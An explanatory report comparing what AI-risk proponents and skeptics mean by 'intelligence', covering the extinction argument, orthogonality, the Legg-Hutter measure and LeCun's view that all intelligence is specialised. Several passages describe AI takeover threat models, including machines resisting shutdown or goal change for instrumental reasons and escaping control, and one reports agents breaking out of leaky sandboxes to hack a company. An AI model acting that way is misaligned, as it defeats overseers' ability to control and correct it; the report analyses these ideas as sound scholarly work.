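# What AI Risk Skeptics and Proponents Mean by "Intelligence"

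## The extinction argument and the place of "intelligence" in it

Researchers, philosophers and the heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies disagree over whether advanced AI could cause human extinction. The worry predates current AI systems. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better machine, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. People would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

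By autumn 2026, the risk of human extinction from AI was in the headlines. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces that month's alarm largely to Coxon's resignation and does not share it. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes LeCun, one of the scientists whose work made present-day AI possible, as not worried "at all" that AI will wipe out humanity.

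Informed people may differ that widely for many reasons, and one possible reason is that they mean different things by "intelligence". Writers in both camps have complained about the vocabulary. In this report, a proponent is someone who holds that advanced AI poses a serious risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of human control. A skeptic rejects that claim or thinks the risk negligible, but may still worry a good deal about other harms, as Franzen does about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

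### The argument in outline

The standard argument fits into three lines. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it from its defenders' writings, though they themselves think it unsound:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

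An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. All three lines of the argument use some form of the word "intelligence", and the argument depends on it in more places than those lines show.

A "superintelligent" machine is usually defined, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. As Müller and Cannon point out, programs such as AlphaZero already play chess and Go at a superhuman level without endangering anyone, and a chess program contains no information about the world beyond the board. The extinction argument needs a machine with much broader abilities, so anyone who thinks that no intelligence is general in this way has a reason to reject the argument at its first step.

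Most writers place artificial general intelligence (AGI) between today's systems and superintelligence. They usually define it as an AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes AGI as performing well across a wide range of tasks, as people do. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, cite a stricter definition as common, that AGI can do everything a human can do, and then ask whether humans are themselves general.

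Good's intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by machines improving machines, is the best-known route from AGI to superintelligence. It requires that a machine can use its intelligence to improve its own design, and that each gain makes the next one easier. A skeptic can accept that machines will be very intelligent but deny that this feedback will occur. The first premise does not require an explosion, since a slow climb to superintelligence would also satisfy it. But an explosion would be faster, so people might have no time to correct their mistakes.

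The next step in the argument is the loss of control, which rests on the idea that people would find it hard to control anything more intelligent than themselves. As Swoboda and colleagues spell out the idea, a superintelligent AI would outdo people at strategic planning, pattern recognition and persuasion, among other things, and so could foresee and counter their attempts to control it. "Intelligence" here means something close to power over events, and the inference from performance at cognitive tasks to results in the world needs separate support.

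The second premise is called the orthogonality thesis. According to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), an agent at almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, which is a goal it pursues for its own sake. An AI might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about calculating digits of pi forever. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, whether or not the ends are worth having. Bostrom writes "more or less any" rather than "any" to allow for exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wants to become stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

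Orthogonality alone does not establish much of a threat. It is a claim about possibility, and Bostrom adds in a note that it leaves open how easy any particular combination would be to build. A machine whose only goal is to compute digits of pi also sounds harmless. Bostrom therefore adds a further thesis, instrumental convergence, which holds that very different final goals favour the same subgoals. The pi machine has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't compute digits if it is shut down. It also has reasons to protect its goal from alteration, to improve its own reasoning and technology, and to gather resources. People could interfere with these subgoals, and their bodies and planet are made of matter the machine could use. "Intelligence" matters here as well, because Bostrom expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to recognise such reasons. He allows exceptions: an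 agent that lacks easy ways to gather resources, or that faces rivals of similar strength, may not find expansion worthwhile.

Swoboda and colleagues add a step before these. People find it difficult to specify exactly what they want, so a machine may end up with a harmful goal even if nobody intends harm. Swoboda and colleagues illustrate this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

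In the third line, "superintelligent" has to mean both the broad competence of the first premise and the goal-neutral skill of the second. Müller and Cannon object that no single sense of the word makes both premises true. Their objection is related to the question of whether a superintelligent machine would reject a destructive goal.

### The people

Skeptics reject different steps of the argument. Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who went on to found AMI Labs, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He also said that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different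 things. This second claim is close to the orthogonality thesis, and a proponent could accept it but reply that a machine with no desire to dominate may still have instrumental reasons to gain power.

François Chollet is an AI researcher and a co-founder of ARC Prize, which runs reasoning tests for AI systems. He mainly disputes the intelligence explosion, because he thinks intelligence exists only in a body, an environment and a culture, all of which limit it. He does not share LeCun's contempt for the idea of AGI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reports his complaint that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, which assumes that such progress is possible.

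Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to the second premise. Swoboda and colleagues quote an April 2024 interview in which she called the extinction claim very unlikely and speculative, and said she did not believe that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values. On this point, LeCun seems closer to Bostrom than to Mitchell.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the danger for longer than most proponents, opens a long report on the intelligence explosion with Good's 1965 paragraph. Bostrom wrote his 2012 paper at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and his 2014 book brought the argument to a wide public. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, uses the Midas story in *Human Compatible* (2019) to explain what goes wrong when people build machines that optimise a fixed objective. The CBS News report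 *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* describes Bengio, LeCun's fellow laureate, as the most cited living scientist.

Demis Hassabis, the Nobel Prize-winning head of Google DeepMind, entered the debate on a narrower point. In a public reply to LeCun, he argued that general intelligence exists and used human brains as his main example.

### Testing for a verbal dispute

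If LeCun denies that anything has general intelligence and Hassabis says every human brain has it, they may disagree about brains or only about what "general intelligence" means. In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers gives a method for finding out. He calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression in the sentence means, and partly verbal when that disagreement explains only part of the dispute.

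Chalmers's opening example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk stays between them and the two always face each other. A group of friends argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. Under Chalmers's method, they stop using the words "go round" and each side gets its own term. "Circle" means passing to the north of the squirrel, then to its east, south and west. "Flank" means being in front of it, then on its right, behind it and on its left. The friends then look for any remaining disagreement that would help to settle the original question if resolved. They find none, because everyone agrees that the man circles the squirrel and does not flank it, so the argument is over. But if one of the friends believes that the squirrel fell asleep halfway and stopped turning, they disagree about whether the man ever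 stood behind it, and somebody has to look at the squirrel because no definition will settle that.

The substitution test is to restate a dispute without the contested word and see what disagreement is left. Chalmers calls this the method of elimination, and he calls the version with a separate term for each side the subscript gambit. He admits one exception, where a concept is so basic that the language has no other words for it and a real dispute becomes impossible to restate. "Intelligence" is unlikely to be such a concept, because people on both sides readily offer substitutes. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a defence of Bostrom's thesis, grants that "intelligence" has too many connotations and proposes "efficiency" as a better term.

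The substitute terms used in the test may themselves be disputed, as "goal", "understanding" and "control" all are, and the test then has to be repeated on them. Its result also applies only to a particular pair of speakers, not to a sentence whoever says it. Chalmers notes that agreement, like disagreement, can be merely about words. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun and Hassabis both maintained that the large language models behind today's chatbots are not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Since one of them thinks human intelligence is general and the other thinks it is specialised, they may have agreed on less than it seemed.

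Even with all the substitutes for "intelligence" in place, someone may still ask which of them is *really* intelligence. Chalmers thinks the answer matters little unless one is interested in the language itself. Not all philosophers agree. *A Socratic essentialist defense of non-verbal definitional disputes* (Koslicki and Massin 2023) defends the view that some disputes over definitions are about the thing defined. But Chalmers's attitude seems right for the extinction argument, which depends on what a machine would do. Bostrom gives the same reason for using a thin, instrumental notion of intelligence.

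The choice of words still matters. Chalmers gives "torture" and "terrorism" as examples of terms whose connotations change how people treat whatever falls under them. In the interview *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), Jordan, a machine-learning pioneer, recalls warning against the term "artificial intelligence" in 2019 and blames it for the present "hysteria".

The later sections on particular exchanges apply the substitution test to what the two sides said. What remains after the test may concern present facts, causal mechanisms, forecasts or values, and different evidence bears on each. Speakers move between these quickly, as LeCun did in Seoul on 12 October 2026. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him saying that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated.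 This is a claim about present facts, which can be tested on existing systems. He also said that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no AI with superpowers could suddenly appear and rule over people. That is a forecast. One can accept the first claim and reject the second, and the first does little to weaken the standard argument, which is about machines that nobody has built yet.

Hubinger's 10% is also a forecast, and it can be stated without the word "intelligence", as the probability that computer systems will have killed everyone by 2036. He and LeCun would disagree about that probability however they defined their terms. Their dispute is therefore at least partly about what will happen, even if some of the reasons for it turn out to be differences over definitions.

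Disagreements over mechanism are harder to spot because both sides can agree on what happened. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked and that the fault lay with leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which they were supposed to run. A proponent can accept nearly all of this, because a system that does exactly what it is asked can still cause harm, as in the story of Midas. The two sides disagree about whether better sandboxes and oversight would hold a much more capable system, and the July incident alone cannot settle that.

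Mitchell's objection that talk of extinction distracts from more important matters is partly a causal claim. Swoboda and colleagues examine one version of that claim, that such talk drives hype and investment in AI, and find no evidence for it. The objection is also partly a value judgement about how much weight a small or uncertain chance of extinction deserves compared with harms that people suffer now. Two people could agree on every probability and definition and still disagree about that weight.

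## Proponents' view: intelligence as the power to achieve goals

Proponents mostly use "intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve chosen goals, whatever they are, in many environments. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most exact version of this definition. They wanted a measure that would apply to people, dogs, flies and robots.

Legg and Hutter started from other people's definitions of intelligence, and their survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), lists about seventy. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a longer paper from the same year, compares ten definitions by psychologists to find what they have in common. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test, wrote about judgement and adapting to circumstances. Robert Sternberg wrote about skill in achieving whatever one wants in life. Nearly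 all ten definitions involve an individual who deals with partly unknown surroundings and succeeds or fails at a goal that the definition doesn't specify. Legg and Hutter concluded that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals "in a wide range of environments".

Other psychologists prefer a list of abilities. Fifty-two experts signed a statement that mentions reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, among others. Legg and Hutter do not dispute the list, but they treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities and add that abilities people lack might have the same effect. A machine that succeeds by means no human uses therefore counts as intelligent just as much as one that thinks the way people do.

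### The Legg-Hutter measure

To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up. A right guess wins both coins. If the coins are fair, the agent should guess one head every time, but if they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The agent's overall score is

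Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

The symbols have these meanings:

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could work out and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
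- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and Legg and Hutter call the one they choose the reference machine.
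- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ (sigma) means "add up", and Υ (upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The limit on total reward means that Legg and Hutter don't have to decide how much an early success should count against a late one, because that is already built into each environment's rewards. The weights need more defence, because there are infinitely many environments and they can't all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already reward people for following this principle. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those numbers and gives 58 next.

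A narrow expert scores badly on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, played chess very well, but chess is one environment among infinitely many, and it could do nothing in the others. Legg and Hutter rank it below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off. They note that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would need its engineers to reprogram it. They are less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialized for the human senses, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might do better. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest score because it always takes the action with the highest expected reward across all these weighted environments. No real computer could run it.

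A toy case with two environments, one simple (K = 2) and one more complex (K = 5), shows how much the weights matter. Agent A does very well in the simple environment and very poorly in the complex one, while agent B is mediocre in the simple one and perfect in the complex one.

| | Simple environment, K = 2 | Complex environment, K = 5 | Total with Legg-Hutter weights | Total with equal weights of ½ |
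|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, 2^(−K) | 0.25 | 0.03125 | | |
| Agent A's expected reward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| Agent B's expected reward | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.156 | 0.75 |

A's total is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.1, or about 0.228, and B's is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.03125 × 1.0, or about 0.156, so A is the more intelligent agent. With equal weights, the order reverses. B comes out ahead whenever the simple environment counts for less than 2.25 times as much as the complex one. A claim that one agent has more *general* intelligence than another is therefore a claim about both what the agents can do and how much each environment should count.

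*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to performance in making decisions, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simple environments more weight. The extinction argument raises another difficulty for this weighting. If the complex environment in the toy case is the world that people live in, B is the agent to worry about, even though A has the higher score. A very high score is still informative, since an agent could only get one by doing well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But the measure seems better suited to explaining what "general" might mean than to ranking machines by the danger they pose.

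Researchers still use the Legg-Hutter score in that explanatory way. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) takes inspiration from it to place AGI, superintelligence and AIXI on one continuum, but does not try to set the exact scores that separate the stages.

### Optimization power

Yudkowsky approaches the same idea from the outcome. His blog post *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) begins with what an observer can predict. If a powerful intelligence has known preferences, one can expect the world to end up somewhere high in its order of preference, even without foreseeing the steps that lead there. To put a number on this, one needs the agent's ranking of outcomes and some way to measure the whole space of outcomes, which may be as simple as counting them. Then

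optimization power in bits = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one ÷ all outcomes).

An outcome in the best 1 of 1,024 is worth 10 bits, because 1,024 is 2 to the 10th power. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that qualify. Another post, *How to measure optimisation power*, gives the example of an outcome in the best one in a million, which is worth 19.9 bits.

A lock with ten on-off switches has 1,024 possible settings. If only one setting opens it, a burglar who wants the lock open and opens it has exerted 10 bits. If any of four settings would open it, the burglar has exerted 8 bits, since 4 in 1,024 is 1 in 256.

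*How to measure optimisation power* also objects that "random try" is undefined, even though a "one-in-a-million" solution means one that would take about a million random tries to match. If four of the switches on the lock have rusted into the right position, for example, only 64 settings remain, and the same open lock counts as 6 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, which reviews several proposals of this kind, makes the baseline explicit by adding a default distribution over outcomes. This default may represent what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. The number of bits depends on the baseline much as the Legg-Hutter score depends on its weights.

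The agent's preferences are also a problem, because after any thirty coin tosses someone could claim that a mind wanted exactly that sequence and hit a target of one in a billion. Yudkowsky answers that we are justified in describing something as a mind only if saying what it wants and how powerful it is lets us describe later observations more briefly, and no simpler account does this equally well. If a coin always lands heads, "it always lands heads" is enough, and there is no need to add that the coin wants to.

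Commenting on the post, the economist Robin Hanson said that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, and that it was not yet clear how intelligence differed from them. The burglar, for example, may have bought the combination. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain. He calls it "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" excludes Deep Blue, much as Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" does, and "efficient" is meant to separate cleverness from merely having resources.

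He disagrees here with Legg and Hutter, who think the definition should not include limits on resources. They argue that if a rat had human powers of learning and problem-solving, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person because it managed with a smaller brain. The AI researcher Pei Wang does include such limits, defining intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) presents his definition alongside theirs. Efficiency does affect the Legg-Hutter score in one way, because an agent that needs less experience to learn a task will usually collect more reward.

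### Where Bostrom and Russell differ

Bostrom uses "instrumental reasoning" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. An agent can have this skill without achieving much. A brilliant planner in a sealed room with no way to send a message would still be highly intelligent by this definition, but would exert hardly any optimization power over the world outside. Bostrom also allows that an agent might be superintelligent without being fully instrumentally rational in every domain.

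Stuart Russell's definition, from *Human Compatible*, is closer to Legg and Hutter's. As Müller and Cannon report it, an entity is more intelligent the more likely its actions are to get it what it wants, given what it has perceived. Bad luck therefore does not count against an agent. Legg and Hutter illustrate the same point with a game. A questioner points to the first of twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" A player who answers "yes" gets the note, and one who answers "no" loses it. After twelve rounds, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer. But in the thirteenth round the questioner will shoot anyone who gives it, so only a player who failed to notice the pattern is likely to survive. Under Yudkowsky's basic formula, the survivor would rate as more intelligent, since the formula scores the outcome. He suggests a variant for scoring plans, which compares a plan's expected value with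 that of all the other possible plans.

Russell's sentence doesn't require breadth, so a chess program whose moves nearly always win would count as very intelligent. Bostrom requires breadth for *super*intelligence, which must extend to "virtually all domains", and Legg and Hutter require it for intelligence itself.

The definitions also differ over where the goals come from. In the Legg-Hutter framework every agent has the same fixed aim, to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Bostrom's machine has a final goal of its own, such as calculating digits of pi. Legg and Hutter admit that a more accurate model would separate the goal system from the environment. They observe that a perfect agent with complete control over its own reward would give itself the maximum forever, and they compare this to taking drugs. The definition of intelligence does not determine whether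 such an agent would lose interest in the rest of the world or take a strong interest in making sure that nobody switched the reward off.

Whether intelligence means a capacity or its results affects the extinction argument. If intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a more intelligent machine will tend to achieve more of its goals almost by definition, and the factual question is whether anyone can build such a machine. If intelligence is skill at reasoning, a very intelligent machine is easier to imagine, but proponents must also show that its reasoning would give it control over events.

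### Why proponents choose this conception

Proponents define intelligence this way mainly because the danger they have in mind comes from what a machine does. Bostrom points out that a system could fall short of every standard of wisdom or morality and still have great influence on the world. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the slightest discomfort on any other day. Parfit calls this irrational. Bostrom does not dispute that, but says the man may still be excellent at planning, and so highly intelligent in the sense that matters for predicting what he will do. Whether a superintelligent machine would reconsider such a goal is a separate question.

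Proponents leave out consciousness for the same reason. Müller and Cannon report that Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine has any experiences, and that he thinks it irrelevant to his argument whether the machine has "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about things. Legg and Hutter say that if a system can solve a huge range of problems, they do not care how it does so. They are responding to two thought experiments. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in an impossibly large table, and John Searle imagined a man who produces perfect Chinese replies by following rules, without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter argue that understanding is relevant to what they want to measure only if it affects performance, in which case their measure already captures the difference.

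They wanted to build powerful and flexible machines and were not arguing about extinction when they wrote this, which gives some reason to doubt that proponents designed the definition to produce a frightening conclusion. The definition also doesn't imply that an intelligent machine is a good one. Yudkowsky (2013) holds in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that whether it is good or bad for an AI to gain great power depends strictly on its goals. Russell defines intelligence by success at objectives but objects to building machines on that pattern, which he calls the "standard model" of AI, according to the show notes for an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast.

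This definition also does well on the substitution test. A proponent can drop the word "intelligence" and describe a machine that is better than people at achieving its goals in most situations it is likely to face. The argument about loss of control is unchanged. A skeptic who replies that such a machine would not *really* be intelligent has not yet given a reason to think it would be safe. But the skeptic can still ask why anyone should expect one machine to have that ability across so many situations, since the definition does not explain this.

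### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity of any kind, and no finite set of tests can confirm that. But if they defined randomness as passing a particular set of tests, anyone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to keep the strong definition and improve the tests. They suggest generating environments at random, testing the agent in each and weighting the results by the length of each environment's program. They would also replace K with a measure that takes running time into account and so can be computed.

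Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to turn the definition into a practical test, and concede that this is not straightforward. In an older, related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-test, people continue sequences of letters whose complexity he had calculated. For example, "a, d, g, j" continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) applies the C-test to large language models. These tests sample only a small part of what the definition covers, and the C-test has no environment for the agent to act on. Yudkowsky likewise thinks nobody can calculate his measure in bits exactly for most real problems, and offers it as a gold standard to aim at.

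The dependence on a reference machine is a more serious problem. Changing the machine can alter K for any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, and Legg and Hutter expected the effect on highly intelligent agents to be minor as long as the machine was simple. But they admitted that a change could reorder agents. In the toy case, a small change is enough. If another machine has a shorter program for the complex environment, so that its K falls from 5 to 3 while the other environment's K stays at 2, A's total is 0.2375 and B's is 0.25, which makes B the more intelligent agent. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted.

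Hutter later helped show how much an agent's score can depend on the weights given to different environments. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, describe an environment in which one first action brings the maximum reward forever and the other brings nothing forever. If this environment counts for 99.9% of the total, every agent that happens to begin with the right action scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however capable it is elsewhere. A subtler example is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a particular policy, and punishes it forever once it departs from that policy. With enough weight on such an environment, any policy a computer could follow, including doing nothing, can get almost the highest possible score. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its designers give it the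 wrong weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

They call the reference machines in their proofs unnatural, but they know of no agreed test of naturalness that a defender could use to rule such machines out. One attempt to find a natural choice mathematically failed, and requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine leaves open which standard machine to use. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that researchers still regard AIXI as a theoretical gold standard, but notes that a bad choice of weights can prevent it from ever learning to act optimally.

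This seems to rule out one objective number for every possible agent. It weakens the extinction argument much less, because that argument is about what a machine could do in the actual world and needs no reference machine. But proponents cannot cite the formula as proof that "more intelligent" has a single meaning across all minds. Legg and Hutter also respond briefly to the related objection that the no free lunch theorem makes general intelligence impossible. They reply that the theorem, unlike their measure, gives every environment equal weight.

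Some critics deny that a single scale of intelligence makes sense. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, observe that the Legg-Hutter weights assume one can compare and add up success in different environments. They give the example of desert ants, which find their way home across featureless ground by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This method suits the desert but would fail in a forest, where landmarks work better. A believer in a universal scale can say that both methods approximately solve one problem, planning a path under uncertainty. The critics answer that only the human observer sees this as one problem. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) similarly concludes that definitions of intelligence are not all about the same thing. It distinguishes acting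 rationally in the moment from improving over a lifetime, and both from a fuller intelligence that includes language, feelings and social life.

Several proponents partly accept that intelligence is not a single quantity. Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence is faster than a human mind, a collective one consists of many minds working together, and a quality one thinks better. Yudkowsky considers larger brains, faster brains, better designs and bigger populations separately, because gains in each may bring different benefits. Legg and Hutter themselves note that a measure of intelligence might give a list of numbers instead of one.

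The argument also doesn't depend on a full ranking of minds. People cannot navigate like desert ants, but they have far more influence over the ants' future than the ants have over theirs. A machine could likewise be worse than people at many things and still take control, if it were much better at the abilities that control depends on, such as planning, persuasion and designing technology. Proponents then have to explain which abilities those are, and why a single machine, or a group of machines acting together, would come to have enough of them.

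## LeCun's view: all intelligence is specialised

LeCun denies that any intelligence is general, including human intelligence. He made his fullest case in a February 2026 paper with three co-authors (Goldfeder et al.). They describe people as specialists in what their ancestors needed to survive, and urge AI researchers to stop aiming at generality and build specialists that learn fast. If they are right, the first premise of the extinction argument might seem to fail, because it requires a machine that is competent at nearly everything.

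### Why people seem general

People call humans general for two reasons. The first is that an educated adult can already do many things, such as making complex plans, moving about, handling small objects and thinking abstractly. The second is that people can train for seemingly any task, whether medicine, advanced mathematics, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues reject both reasons as circular, arguing that people define generality by what humans do and then hold humans up as the model of it.

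Goldfeder and colleagues argue that evolution explains people's everyday abilities. Walking across a room feels easy because our ancestors' survival depended on moving well. Yet walking is hard for computers, much harder than chess, which people find difficult. Roboticists call this contrast Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec. Goldfeder and colleagues add that an ordinary educated adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. This is a weak objection to the claim that people have general intelligence, since few who make that claim think everyone excels at everything.

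The argument from training is harder to dismiss, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept part of it. They say people adapt remarkably well, but only to the sorts of task they evolved for. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, has adapted to chess as well as any human can, yet programs that play far better are not particularly difficult to write. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. One could object that "good at chess" always implies a comparison, and that they merely compare him with computers instead of other people. But the example shows that the best human performance can be far below what is possible. Proponents can also use it as a reason to expect machines to keep improving past the human level.

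On this view, people overlook their own limits because they can list only the problems they can imagine. LeCun made the same point in a lecture at Columbia University (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). Suppose ten on-off switches control a lamp. The switches have 1,024 possible settings, and a rule specifies which of them turn the lamp on. There are 2^1024 such rules, a number with 309 digits. A person can easily learn "on whenever the third switch is up", but nearly all the rules have no pattern, and learning one of those would mean memorising whether the lamp is on for each of the 1,024 settings. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people, with their limited time, memory and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

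So people's feeling that their intelligence is general is poor evidence that it is. But hardly anyone would want to learn a patternless lamp rule, and Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks from their definition of the intelligence they want to build. The blind spots that matter are those that hide useful tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation, which some animals can do and people cannot do well. Hassabis, who holds that brains can in principle learn anything computable, rejects their conclusion.

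### Sorting the definitions of AGI

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI by whether the system must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. They also sort them by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or only the important things humans can do. They set aside whether the system has subjective experience, because engineers can't test for it.

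They also require a useful definition to meet three criteria. It must be feasible, so that someone could in principle build what it describes. It must be internally consistent, so a definition of *general* intelligence has to describe something truly general. And it must be assessable, so that there is a clear way to measure progress. The table applies their scheme to four well-known definitions, including the one in OpenAI's charter, and to their own proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI).

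| Definition | Do or learn? | Which tasks? | Verdict of Goldfeder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in a wide range of environments | Do | Anything computable | Not feasible, because no system with finite resources could be strong at so much |
| Hassabis: doing nearly every cognitive task that people can do | Do | Anything humans can do, if it is cognitive | Not consistent, because it is limited to human tasks and omits physical ones |
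| OpenAI: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Do | Important things humans can do | Not assessable, because the list of tasks to test keeps growing |
| Chollet: acquiring new skills efficiently | Learn | A chosen range, with people as the benchmark | Not consistent, because he calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense |
| SAI | Learn | Anything important | Meets all three criteria |

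The verdict on Legg and Hutter seems too harsh. Their formula gives every agent a score, whether or not anyone builds the highest-scoring one. It also rewards fast learning, not just existing skill.

The consistency criterion depends on taking "general" to mean "covering everything". The word can also mean "very broad", as in "general store", and with that meaning most of the inconsistencies in the table disappear. Goldfeder and colleagues expect the complaint that they are quibbling about a word. They answer that words matter a great deal when a whole field is choosing its goal, and that the belief in human generality has led researchers to aim at imitating people, which they consider far too modest. That may be a good reason for engineers to drop the word "general", but it is not a reason to expect less capable machines.

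### SAI and superintelligence

According to the paper's abstract, SAI could learn to outdo people "at anything important that we can do" and could also do work that they cannot. The paper's formal definition is broader and covers "any task humans can do", along with useful tasks that people cannot do. The paper measures such a system by how fast it learns new tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues do not define usefulness, and leave others to decide whether it means economic value, social agreement or something else. SAI therefore seems to share the fault they find in OpenAI's definition, because checking that a system can learn every important task requires first deciding which tasks are important and then testing many of them.

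Bostrom's superintelligence already far exceeds people in almost every domain, whereas SAI only has to be able to *learn* to exceed them, by any margin. The faster it learns, the less this difference matters. A system that needs a week to become the world's best hacker or persuader is not much safer than one that already has the skill. It may even be harder to test, because evaluators who examine it before it learns the skill will not see what it can do afterwards.

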